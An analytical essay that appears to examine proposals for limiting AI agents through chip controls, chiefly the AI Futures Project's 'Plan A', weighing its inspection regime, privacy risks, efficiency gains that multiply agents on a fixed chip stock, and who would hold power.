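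One company could buy every place on a ledger capped at 5 million entries for $4.4 million, if the fees didn't rise as it bought them. This rules out the simplest way to enforce the cap, which is a program on the ledger that refuses further entries and allows officials no exceptions.

Ramil and colleagues propose binding an agent's actions to an accountable human. This helps trace a scam, but a quota would still need someone to ensure that each person enrols only once, and whoever did that would be much like an ordinary registrar.

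### Counting chips instead of agents

A different approach is to leave agents unregistered and control the hardware. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, a detailed scenario based on this approach. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040.

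Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the two countries would do this without trusting each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the high power use of large data centres, and then move them to sites where each country could send inspectors. The project estimates that this tracing would find 98.5% of existing chips.

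In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists the main rules. Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would have to register and admit inspectors, and customers would need permission to resell. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually the chips would contain software that let either government halt them at any time. Companies could not train new open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) after 2030, but they would have to publish their research.

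Other proposals also rely on hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the computing used to train a model and verify this by tracking chips and their use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways to locate chips. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, but they need physical access. Alternatively, a chip could prove its location remotely, for example by how quickly it answers a signed message. Since light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. That may be enough to establish which country it is in without revealing what it is computing.

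None of these plans aims to limit the number of agents. Plan A describes a future with millions or even billions of AIs as capable as the brightest humans. It predicts that they will take over most white-collar work, and proposes compensating people with a dividend instead of protecting their jobs.

### Are chip rules ordinary regulation?

Alexander thinks critics who call Plan A an Orwellian dystopia ignore how governments regulate everything else. He compares it with American rules on controlled substances such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and most people who have nothing to do with these drugs never notice the rules. He expects Plan A to raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent, and to move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory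 burden. Some of his writing went into Plan A, but he says his posts give only his own opinion.

The comparison works well for factories but less well for privacy, because pharmacies enter each sale of these drugs in a database that every doctor in the state can search. Alexander, a psychiatrist, also says the rules cause missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages. Plan A has no equivalent database of people who use AI, but data centres process details of their customers' lives, such as the plumber's receipts, that a pill factory never receives. The risk to her depends mostly on what the inspectors can see in the data centre, which the comparison with drug factories doesn't show.

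Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, made this objection to Plan A. He argued that network taps, which let inspectors monitor a data centre's traffic, and the power to shut down most training would give governments tools of repression. In his view, the plan's checks are designed to catch a country that breaks the deal, not one that abuses its own citizens. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the plan's authors, replies that the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and can take control of an AI company or block its exports. It argues that the taps would spread power by letting the public and other governments see what only Washington can see now.

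The reply is convincing about shutdowns, since the US government's order to Anthropic in June took two models offline without any special hardware, but it is less convincing about surveillance. A permanent tap could remove a company's chance to object to government requests for records, which Google used to make police in Virginia narrow a request for phone locations.

Much would depend on how inspectors verify what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could report how much computing a company used, or that it had deployed a model, while protecting confidential information. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that checking only totals, such as the computing used to train a model, would probably not be enough. Countries that distrust each other therefore have a reason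 to ask for more detail, even if neither is interested in what ordinary people are doing.

Plan A also asks consumer AI services to keep none of their users' data, which would be more private than current practice. After a mass shooting in Canada in February, it emerged that about a dozen OpenAI employees had earlier debated whether to report the attacker's account to the police. But Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban on open-weight models without the parts of the plan that spread power. It could also drop the privacy rule, and the other country might not object.

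Some of this regulation already exists. According to Alexander, the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 that require chipmakers to check who their customers are and how well those customers guard the chips. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai criticises American export reviews as one-way transparency, because applicants must disclose sensitive details to the United States, such as what a data centre is for. Plan A would make inspections mutual between the two largest powers, but other countries would still have much less say.

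### A fixed stock of chips runs more agents every year

Chips are easier to count than agents, and 98.5% would be excellent coverage if the estimate is right. But the number of agents also depends on how much computing each one needs:

number of agents = (computing power of all chips × share used for agents) ÷ computing power per agent.

Suppose a country freezes its stock of chips when they run 1 million agents, and every year better software halves the computing each agent needs. After three years, the same chips will run 8 million agents. To keep the number at 1 million, the government would have to remove half the remaining chips each year, leaving an eighth of the original stock by then.

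Halving may be a cautious assumption. Alexander says the price of AI output falls about 40-fold a year, while computing power gets 30% cheaper. If profit margins stay the same, the computing power needed for the same output must be falling about 28-fold a year. The number of agents probably wouldn't grow that fast, because people spend some of the savings on more capable models.

Limits on training could even increase the number of agents. An earlier AI Futures Project proposal, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, recommended a registry of chips and a way to refit data centres so that they could run models but not train them. If half of a country's chips were training models and then switched to running agents, the 8 million agents in the third year would become 16 million.

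A government could respond by banning the more efficient software, but Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a danger in this. Under Plan A, companies publish their new techniques and the participating countries decide which are too dangerous to use. The banned techniques pile up, and a country that secretly adopted them all could make a sudden leap. Forethought worries about a runaway increase in AI capabilities, but banned techniques would also pile up under a cap. After three years of banned improvements, a company that used them all could run eight times as many agents overnight on the chips it already had.

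People disagree about how far software can advance without more chips. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing. Even if the second commenter is right, AI agents could put bookkeepers out of work without being superhuman.

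### Agents on home computers

Alexander says nobody would need a licence for a laptop under Plan A. A single advanced AI chip costs about $40,000, and ordinary computers are bad at training large models together because they lose so much time exchanging data. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, the plan would consider limiting sales or redesigning the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

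All of this concerns training. A small model that sorts receipts can run on a single computer, and a chip that can't train a model may still be able to run one. If 20 million home computers can each run one such agent, and a tenth of them are doing so at any moment, then 2 million agents are running outside the limit, twice as many as the data centres in the example ran at the start.

Plan A would not involve searching people's computers for existing open-weight models. With new ones banned, home agents would gradually fall behind the best models, but an agent from 2030 might still be good enough for bookkeeping in 2035. To include home agents in a cap, a government would have to license ordinary computers or search them, and most of the people it searched could be innocent.

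### Who would hold the power

| Arrangement | Who gains power | Who can learn about a household's agents | Who can stop them | Whether it caps agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing registrars | Registrars that most checkpoints accept | Each registrar, about its own customers | The household's registrar, or all of them if they share lists | Only if they compare enrolments and count running copies |
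| Three keys out of five | The five bodies and whoever appoints them | Any three bodies together | The registrar, unless suspension also takes three signatures | No better than the register it protects |
| Access logs | People in the register, slightly | The registrar, but people can see who looked | The registrar | No better than the register it protects |
| Public ledger | Issuers, and companies that analyse or serve the ledger | Anyone, in part | Issuers and checkpoints | No; one owner can hold many entries and run copies under each |
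| Chip limit | Owners of data centres and the states that inspect them | The company running the agents, and perhaps inspectors | The company, one customer at a time; a state, a whole data centre at once | No; it limits computing power |

Under a chip limit, no registrar would decide which agents run. Data centres would sell scarce computing to whoever paid most. If this doubled the price of running an agent from $100 to $200 a month, the 240 striking households, with $10 a month each, could together run 12 agents instead of 24, and their landlord could run 500 instead of 1,000. He would still have about 42 agents for each of theirs, and the owners of the chips would collect the higher price.

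The company that ran the tenants' agents could also close their accounts. The tenants would probably find another supplier, because Plan A expects about ten AI companies in 2035 to have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power, spread over three to six countries. A government that could only switch off the chips couldn't single the tenants out, because it would have to halt everyone else's agents in the same data centre too. But either Washington or Beijing could halt the chips, while other countries joined the arrangement as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". A tenant in one of those countries could lose her agents on the orders of a foreign government she had no vote in.
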